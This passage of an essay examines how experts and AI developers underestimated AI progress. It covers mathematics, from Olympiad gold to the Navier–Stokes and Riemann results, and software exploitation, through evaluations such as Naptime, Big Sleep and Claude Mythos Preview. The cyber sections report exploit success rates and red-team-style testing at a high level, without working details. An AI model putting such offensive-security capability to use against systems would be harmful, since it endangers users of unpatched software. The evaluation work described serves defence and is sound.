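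Christiano's reasoning was more accurate than the probability he gave. On the market's page, he wrote that he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem. The sixth problem in 2025 was a hard one in combinatorics, and OpenAI's model did not solve it. But he had also thought that if an AI did win gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem-proving program in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough, and instead a language model won gold in a year that required 35. Shortly before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

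OpenAI's researchers disagreed. When Brown asked Wei in his first week at the company when a model would win gold, Wei thought 2025 "really unlikely". Brown says that about two months before the contest he was willing to bet on success. A colleague told him there was no chance and said he would take two-to-one odds against it, which implies a probability of less than a third. The colleague then declined because he did not want to bet against the team. Hsu was not very optimistic either, and thought the model still had to improve quite a bit. By the time of the contest, Wei considered gold a strong possibility but not a certainty.

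Sequoia Capital interviewed the three researchers after the win, so they may have played up the odds against them to make a better story. But their memories were fresh, and they describe their own doubts as well as those of others. Brown says the result surprised people inside OpenAI, many of whom had been sceptical of Wei's technique. Expectations therefore varied within the company. The few people who had seen the new technique working were more confident than their colleagues, who had little more evidence than the traders did.

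The model gave some indication of its own limits. On the sixth problem, it used a lot of computation and then returned "no answer" rather than a false proof. Brown describes a Stanford mathematician who had asked him to try the same hard problem on each new reasoning model. The latest model also failed, but unlike the earlier ones, it recognised that it had.

### How far away the famous problems seemed

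In the same interview, Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems within a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Wei answered that they were "still very far away".

He based this on how long people take to solve a problem. In about two years, models had gone from school exercises that take a good student a few seconds to Olympiad problems that take about an hour and a half. A research result might take 1,500 hours, and a Millennium problem tens or hundreds of thousands of hours.

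Wei did not calculate a date, but one can be estimated from his figures. The increase from a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes is a factor of 1,000. If progress had continued at a factor of 1,000 every two years, models would have needed another three years and four months, until late 2028, to improve by a factor of 100,000, from 1.5 hours to 150,000 hours. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, a little over a year after the interview.

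Outsiders made much larger errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would take about 30 years, until about 2054, to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium problem, but it took 21 months.

Todd was also far off, although he followed the field closely and was more optimistic than most. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

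Todd gives two reasons for the low forecast. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged the size of small improvements. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, and an equally large improvement takes it from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this, and that a forecaster can easily expect 12% instead.

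Another weakness of Todd's forecast for famous problems was that he expected a larger gap between finding answers somebody already knew, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Wei made a similar distinction when he called the gap between contests and research "very intimidating". Expecting such a gap was reasonable in 2025, because models had solved many contest problems but almost no important open ones.

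A few people did expect rapid progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Solutions that already existed

OpenAI at first overestimated what its models had done with open problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 some OpenAI researchers promoted breakthroughs by the company's model GPT-5. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, posted that the model had found solutions to Erdős problems.

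GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions to the problems. Bloom had not known of these papers, so his site still listed the problems as open. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck conceded that the model had found only solutions in the literature, Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". Finding an obscure paper that a specialist has missed is useful, but it is a different ability from the one Weil had announced. Weil had also misjudged something the model had already done, which should have been easier to judge than what it would do next.

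OpenAI made a smaller error in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. The group kept the answers encrypted while AI developers tried the questions. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. After reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis, it decided one of the six was wrong.

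A proof can run to dozens of pages and contain one false step, so even a model's developer may not know whether its proof is correct. Later in 2026, developers reduced this problem by having their models translate proofs into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People then need to confirm only that the Lean statement being proved matches the original question.

By then some outsiders had begun to expect AI to solve open problems. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, Epoch AI predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had. Epoch kept ownership of the benchmark this time. It sells access to the programs that check proposed answers and reports that OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

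### The unit distance conjecture

The first of the famous results came in May 2026, on a question that Erdős asked in 1946. He wanted to know how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, 90 along its rows and 90 along its columns. A larger square grid has a little under 2n.

Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that exceed the limit for some fixed ε.

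OpenAI had not singled out this problem. eWeek quotes the company as saying that it tested a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. The model had no special training in mathematics or in searching for proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, adds that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. It also presents results on ten more problems, each with a main question on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least ten years.

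OpenAI evidently thought success was possible, or it would not have run the test. But it did not need an opinion about any particular problem, because it could try the whole collection and see what the model solved. This was often easier than forecasting, and it soon became the company's usual method.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they say that

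∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force. The left side is acceleration and the right side is the sum of the forces per unit of mass, so this is Newton's second law applied to a fluid. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid does not compress.

The Millennium problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Viscosity tends to even out differences in speed, which works against such a breakdown. The question had been open for about 90 years.

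OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and that the model was doing unusually well in mathematics. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and on some easier questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Sam Altman said afterwards that the company had heard about a success by Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too".

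OpenAI did not know which answer to expect, so it asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown. One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (ν = 0). Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that a flow under the Euler equations can break down even with no outside force (f = 0). OpenAI writes that this "surprised us". The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups.

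A group of around 10,000 agents had a solution after about 88 hours. They found a smooth force that acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex, which spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. In a simplified case where the speed doubles each time the region's width, length and height halve, the square of the speed grows fourfold while the volume falls to an eighth, so the region's energy halves. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

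Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their approach after hearing of their work, and asked whether it had trained its model on drafts they had entered into its coding tool (Willison 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*; Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI denied seeing or using their work and acknowledged that they had proved the Euler result first, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

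The rumour was wrong. No one had solved two Millennium problems, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a force. OpenAI therefore discovered what its model could do partly because it was mistaken about a rival. It had already noticed the model's large improvement and might soon have tried the problem anyway, since the model had been in training for only four days when the rumour arrived. But OpenAI does not mention any such plan in its account. It chose Navier–Stokes as its main target only after the Euler result, which it had not expected.

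The attempt also shows why human working time was a poor guide to what a model could solve. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a century without a break. That is more than Wei's highest estimate for a Millennium problem, but the agents could do it in 88 hours because they worked in parallel. They used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens they used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

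Specialists were surprised too. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the general approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that they were "a little bit in shock". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important that AI had yet produced, by a significant margin.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced a result on about one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

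These results cost much less than the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from giving one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

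Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Among the others and their companions, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. They add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI clearly expected the model to solve some of the 4,000 problems, but it could not have known which. If it had known, it could have skipped most of the 3,600 that the model didn't solve. It also could not have predicted the number of solutions from an earlier success rate. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's previous announcement implied a rate of 45%, nearly five times the rate this time. Such rates depend heavily on which problems a company chooses. Even a correct estimate of the average would not have shown that the solved problems would include some of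 the best-known questions in number theory.

One of these was a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions had remained open. OpenAI's model produced a 62-page argument, which relies on two other new results from the same release, that no algorithm exists for fractions either.

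### VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

Two of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science were solved in November 2026. The first, whether VP ≠ VNP, concerns how hard it is to calculate certain sums. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products, and the determinant subtracts half of them. Those minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps. With the best known methods for the permanent, the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra row and column.

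VP ≠ VNP is the statement that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed quickly using only additions and multiplications. Computer scientists had tried to prove it since the late 1970s, partly because it resembles the question of whether P equals NP. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof written by AI, and OpenAI released another soon afterwards, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. Both proofs came with versions in Lean.

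The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

In August, an Anthropic staff member asked Claude to make a serious attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) calls this an "unreasonable challenge" and says readers might have expected it to fail, which it did. Claude did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

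OpenAI's October release came much closer. In a 199-page paper, its model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, this also rules out real parts below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the strip. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a thin region at each edge that narrows higher up.

The result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving an intermediate result this strong without also proving the hypothesis. OpenAI said its standard procedure had not produced this proof, so the proof probably took much more than three hours of computation.

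In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, about three months after Anthropic had called the attempt unreasonable.

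## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

A model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers could harm many people. OpenAI published an estimate of GPT-4's hacking ability when it released the model in 2023. That estimate and several later ones from AI companies were low, or at least easy to misread, and outsiders soon got better results from publicly available models. In 2026 Anthropic found a large jump in hacking ability in one of its own models before anyone else did, and decided not to release that model to the public.

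A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private files or take control of a computer. An exploit is a program or input that does so. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had no time to fix it. Once they know, they usually publish a fix, and the flaw gets a number and a short description in a public catalogue called CVE. Many users install the fix late, and until then attackers can exploit a publicly known flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Many flaws only crash a program, and modern software has layers of protection, so an attacker may have to combine several flaws to do any damage.

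### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

For GPT-4's system card, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test the model. They found that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the code fit in the prompt, but was poor at building exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities and worse at finding new ones.

A year later, researchers at the University of Illinois got a very different result (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They collected 15 published flaws in open-source software and wrote a 91-line agent program that let a model browse the web, run commands and edit files. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of single attempts, at an average cost of $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per success. The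 researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25. Nine other language models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none of the flaws, though the scanners could not run on some of the software and do not exploit flaws by themselves.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities. It identified the right vulnerability in five cases but could rarely exploit it. This result supports what OpenAI had written about finding new flaws.

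Many security specialists doubted the claim by Fang and colleagues that their agent could exploit known software flaws on its own. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, points out that exploits for 11 of the flaws were already public, most of them a few lines long and linked from the flaw's official entry. The agent could search the web, so it may have copied them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt for ethical reasons, and Rohlf could not get their code or the model's outputs, so nobody outside the team could check what the agent had done.

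The sample was also small. Even if the researchers had drawn their 15 flaws at random, 13 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%. But they could use only flaws they managed to reproduce, which probably favoured simple ones.

The study also tested a later version of GPT-4 than the one in OpenAI's system card. This version had tools, and its training data ran to November 2023, eight months after the original release. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits, but fairly good evidence that it made existing ones easier to use, which OpenAI's comparison with existing tools had missed. For a company that has not installed a fix, it makes little difference whether the attacker's software invented the exploit or looked it up. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a follow-up study, makes a bolder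 claim in its title about groups of agents working together.

### The same test with ordinary tools

Meta, which develops the Llama models, published its own tests in *CyberSecEval 2* in April 2024 (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit it. Most models failed to solve the tests completely. The researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. But models with better general coding skills scored higher, and the researchers thought the ability to exploit flaws might grow along with those skills.

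Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated some of the tests. They considered Meta's version unrealistically hard because the model had to answer immediately, with no chance to reason or try anything out. They built an agent program called Naptime, which let the model look through the code, watch it run and do calculations. Naptime also checked automatically whether an answer worked, so the model could make several independent attempts. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo on two types of memory-handling error. A score of 1 means the model solved every problem.

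| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for this model on the buffer overflow tests. Repeated attempts alone would have raised that to 0.20, and the tools account for most of the remaining gain. On memory corruption, Glazunov and Brand at first reached 0.76, compared with a best score of 0.24 in Meta's paper. They then noticed that some problems had an unintended easy solution. The table shows their lower scores after removing it. Both rows use a better method of detecting crashes.

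The wording of the prompt also mattered. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the score of a smaller Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

They warned that testers could overlook a breakthrough if their methods limited a model's performance. But they did not think they had found one, and wrote that models still needed to improve substantially before affecting security researchers' daily work. Meta's scores had therefore been far too low, but its practical conclusion was about right. That August, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) judged the company's next model, Llama 3 405B, in much the same way, describing it as better than its competitors at one type of exploit but without "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

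### Flaws in real software

Naptime developed into Big Sleep, an agent built jointly by Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related, unfixed problems. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model already on sale. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release.

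The Big Sleep team believed that its discovery of a flaw in SQLite was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's existing tests had missed the flaw, including fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software enormous numbers of varied inputs and waits for a crash. The team failed to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time, but still thought that a fuzzer designed for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

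*GPT-4o System Card* (2024), from the same period, gave little indication that such a find was possible. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. With ten attempts at each, the model completed 19% of the challenges for school pupils, none of those for college students and 1% of those for professionals. It often started with a sensible strategy but did not try another when that one failed.

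GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from different companies, so the comparison is loose. Even for the same model, a contest score would have been a poor guide to how well it could find vulnerabilities in real software. The score measures the share of set problems a model solves, whereas a search of real software succeeds if a single attempt finds something, and a crash shows which attempt did. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 can be useful if failures take few resources and are easy to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) mentioned Big Sleep's discovery but judged that traditional methods of finding vulnerabilities were dominant.

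In May 2025 an outsider, Sean Heelan, used OpenAI's o3 to find a more difficult flaw without any agent program. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes his test of the model on a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw there by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

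Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another run described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, which turned out to be a real zero-day. Some of o3's reports also correctly stated that Heelan's proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate. Repetition was essential, since a flaw with a 1% chance of being found in one run has a 63% chance of being found at least once in 100. But there were also about 50 mistaken reports for each correct one, and an expert had to read them.

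OpenAI had released o3 the month before. The *o3-mini System Card* had rated o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model, a "Low" risk for cybersecurity, and OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold. Heelan's discovery is consistent with that judgment, because the threshold requires much more than finding a flaw, and Heelan did not report that o3 had exploited the one it found. Heelan also thought that expert researchers were in no danger of being replaced. But o3 could still be useful to a hacker without reaching "High". Heelan wrote that results on real problems had never quite lived up to the hype in the period from GPT-4 until o3.

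### Two exploits in several hundred attempts

Scores on official tests then rose quickly. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, so Anthropic built a harder test from old flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic was surprised by how many of these flaws the next model, Opus 4.6, could reproduce.

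Some of the old flaws might have been in the model's training data, so Anthropic next had it search the current version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reported a serious flaw after twenty minutes. It found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in total. A Mozilla representative said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that Mozilla had mobilised several teams to deal with them, much as it would for a security incident.

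Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn these flaws into exploits. It ran the model several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and got two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which normally stops a successful attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and that this gave defenders the advantage. It added that the gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

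Other evidence from 2026 suggested that the gap was already small on easier targets. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan tested two agents on a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript and is much smaller than a browser. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to build their own by reading the code and experimenting. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour.

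### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had closed the gap. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model, which produced a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not different flaws. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were tested under the same conditions, both without the sandbox.

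Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure each model can cause, from a simple crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). With one run at each of about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did about the same. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest tiers and took full control of ten fully patched programs, which no earlier model had done. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker can choose which successes to use.

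Anthropic then used the model to search current software and found thousands of vulnerabilities that the company considered serious. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. The model also found a flaw in software that isolates cloud customers from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

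Outsiders could check little of this at first, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic read 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports and exploits it was withholding. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that gives the same code. Once Anthropic publishes the documents, anyone will be able to confirm that it had them in April.

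### What Anthropic had expected

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and acting independently. Only Anthropic knows what went into the training, but the explanation is plausible, and Meta's researchers had suggested the same one in 2024.

Gradual improvement in general skills can also produce a jump this large, because an exploit requires many steps and one mistake can ruin it. The same effect made GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers seem to appear suddenly.

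Anthropic was therefore right about the direction when it predicted in March that the gap would close, but it gave no date or number, and "unlikely to last very long" could have meant a year. The prediction may not have been much of a forecast. Carlini and colleagues describe what they had found "over the past month", so Anthropic must have begun testing Mythos Preview at about the time it published the March statement, and may already have seen early results. The company had certainly not prepared a way to measure the change. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploitation was hard enough for the model when Anthropic announced it.

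Two harder tests had appeared by then. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It leaves an important defence switched on. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The ExploitGym figures in the table are for a version with the defences switched off and a limit of two hours per flaw.

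| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in the Firefox test | 2 | 181 |
| Full takeovers in Anthropic's open-source test | 0 | 10 |
| Flaws fully exploited in ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Flaws exploited in ExploitGym, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Outside researchers designed the last two tests, and ExploitBench's designers checked Anthropic's transcripts. Mythos Preview exploited one flaw in a way that one of those designers, Seunghyun Lee, and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complicated. Still, the model succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, or about 17%, though some of the rest may be impossible to exploit fully.

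### The restricted release

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before other people had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing did. They fear that attackers will benefit more in the short run, because an attacker can use a new exploit immediately, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it.

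Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to find the flaw, and a later experiment shows that defenders may have little time to install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. In 2020, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant studied.

Anthropic already had working exploits when it decided to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for nine months without measuring whether anyone could do harm with it. Anthropic did not expect the restriction to last. It wanted to develop safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests, try them on a weaker model and eventually release models as capable as Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that such models would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, whichever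 company made them.

### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched it on many security tests, without any catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

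One analysis combined about fifteen exploitation tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone extrapolating the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026 instead of April.

Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 had looked as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the tests, which hid the difference between them. The difference showed on the newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

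The size of the lead depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues also measured how much simulated money AI models could steal from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, which is a clear lead but much smaller than the difference between 2 and 181.

The case is much weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. This only partly supports the sceptics,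 because recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

The best evidence on their side comes from curl, a program for transferring data whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. Mozilla was more impressed and compared the model to an elite security researcher, though the model had not found any new type of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage here is that it makes fewer false reports and judges better which flaws are serious. That would matter a lot in practice, because Heelan had to read about 50 mistaken reports for every correct one. A model that can build an exploit can also show that a flaw is real.

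Anthropic's figures are therefore evidence of a large and unusually sudden improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities, but not of a comparable improvement in finding them, which Opus 4.6 and other models could already do well.

### Outside testers

Outsiders corrected the early estimates partly because they had better tools than the developers' testers and partly because they knew what to look for. Project Zero's staff modelled Naptime on their own methods, and Heelan had a newly discovered flaw that could not have been in o3's training data. By 2026 developers had caught up in this respect. Anthropic employed experienced security researchers and could run an unreleased model thousands of times, which helps explain why it was the first to find the jump in capability.

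Outside testers still provided a useful check on the developer's claims. The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these tests, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But testers need access to the model that the developer will release. Those who had only the early version of Mythos Preview underestimated it, and ARC Evals had faced the same difficulty with GPT-4.

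Tests of models' hacking abilities have to be repeated often because the models improve quickly. The research organisation RAND found that the models of 2025 gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that by April 2026 AI agents had made hacking skills far more widely available, even to people without expertise. Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, described an earlier part of this change in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. It found that publicly available models had improved greatly in eighteen months but still needed people to set overall goals and correct errors.

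## Forecasts that developers put on record

In March 2026, Anthropic predicted that its models would soon catch up at exploiting software flaws, a few weeks before the result. AI developers seldom publish forecasts in advance like this. Their advance statements are usually warnings that a model may soon be dangerous, targets for their own research or remarks by chief executives, and are often worded so that the outcome can be disputed. The table lists seven such statements from 2025.

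| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Agents went on sale, with little visible effect on companies' results | Outsiders |
| February | OpenAI | Models will soon be able to help novices make known biological threats | OpenAI treated a model as able to in July, without proof | OpenAI |
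| February | Anthropic | The next model may well need stronger safeguards | The next model got them in May | Anthropic |
| March | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Anthropic |
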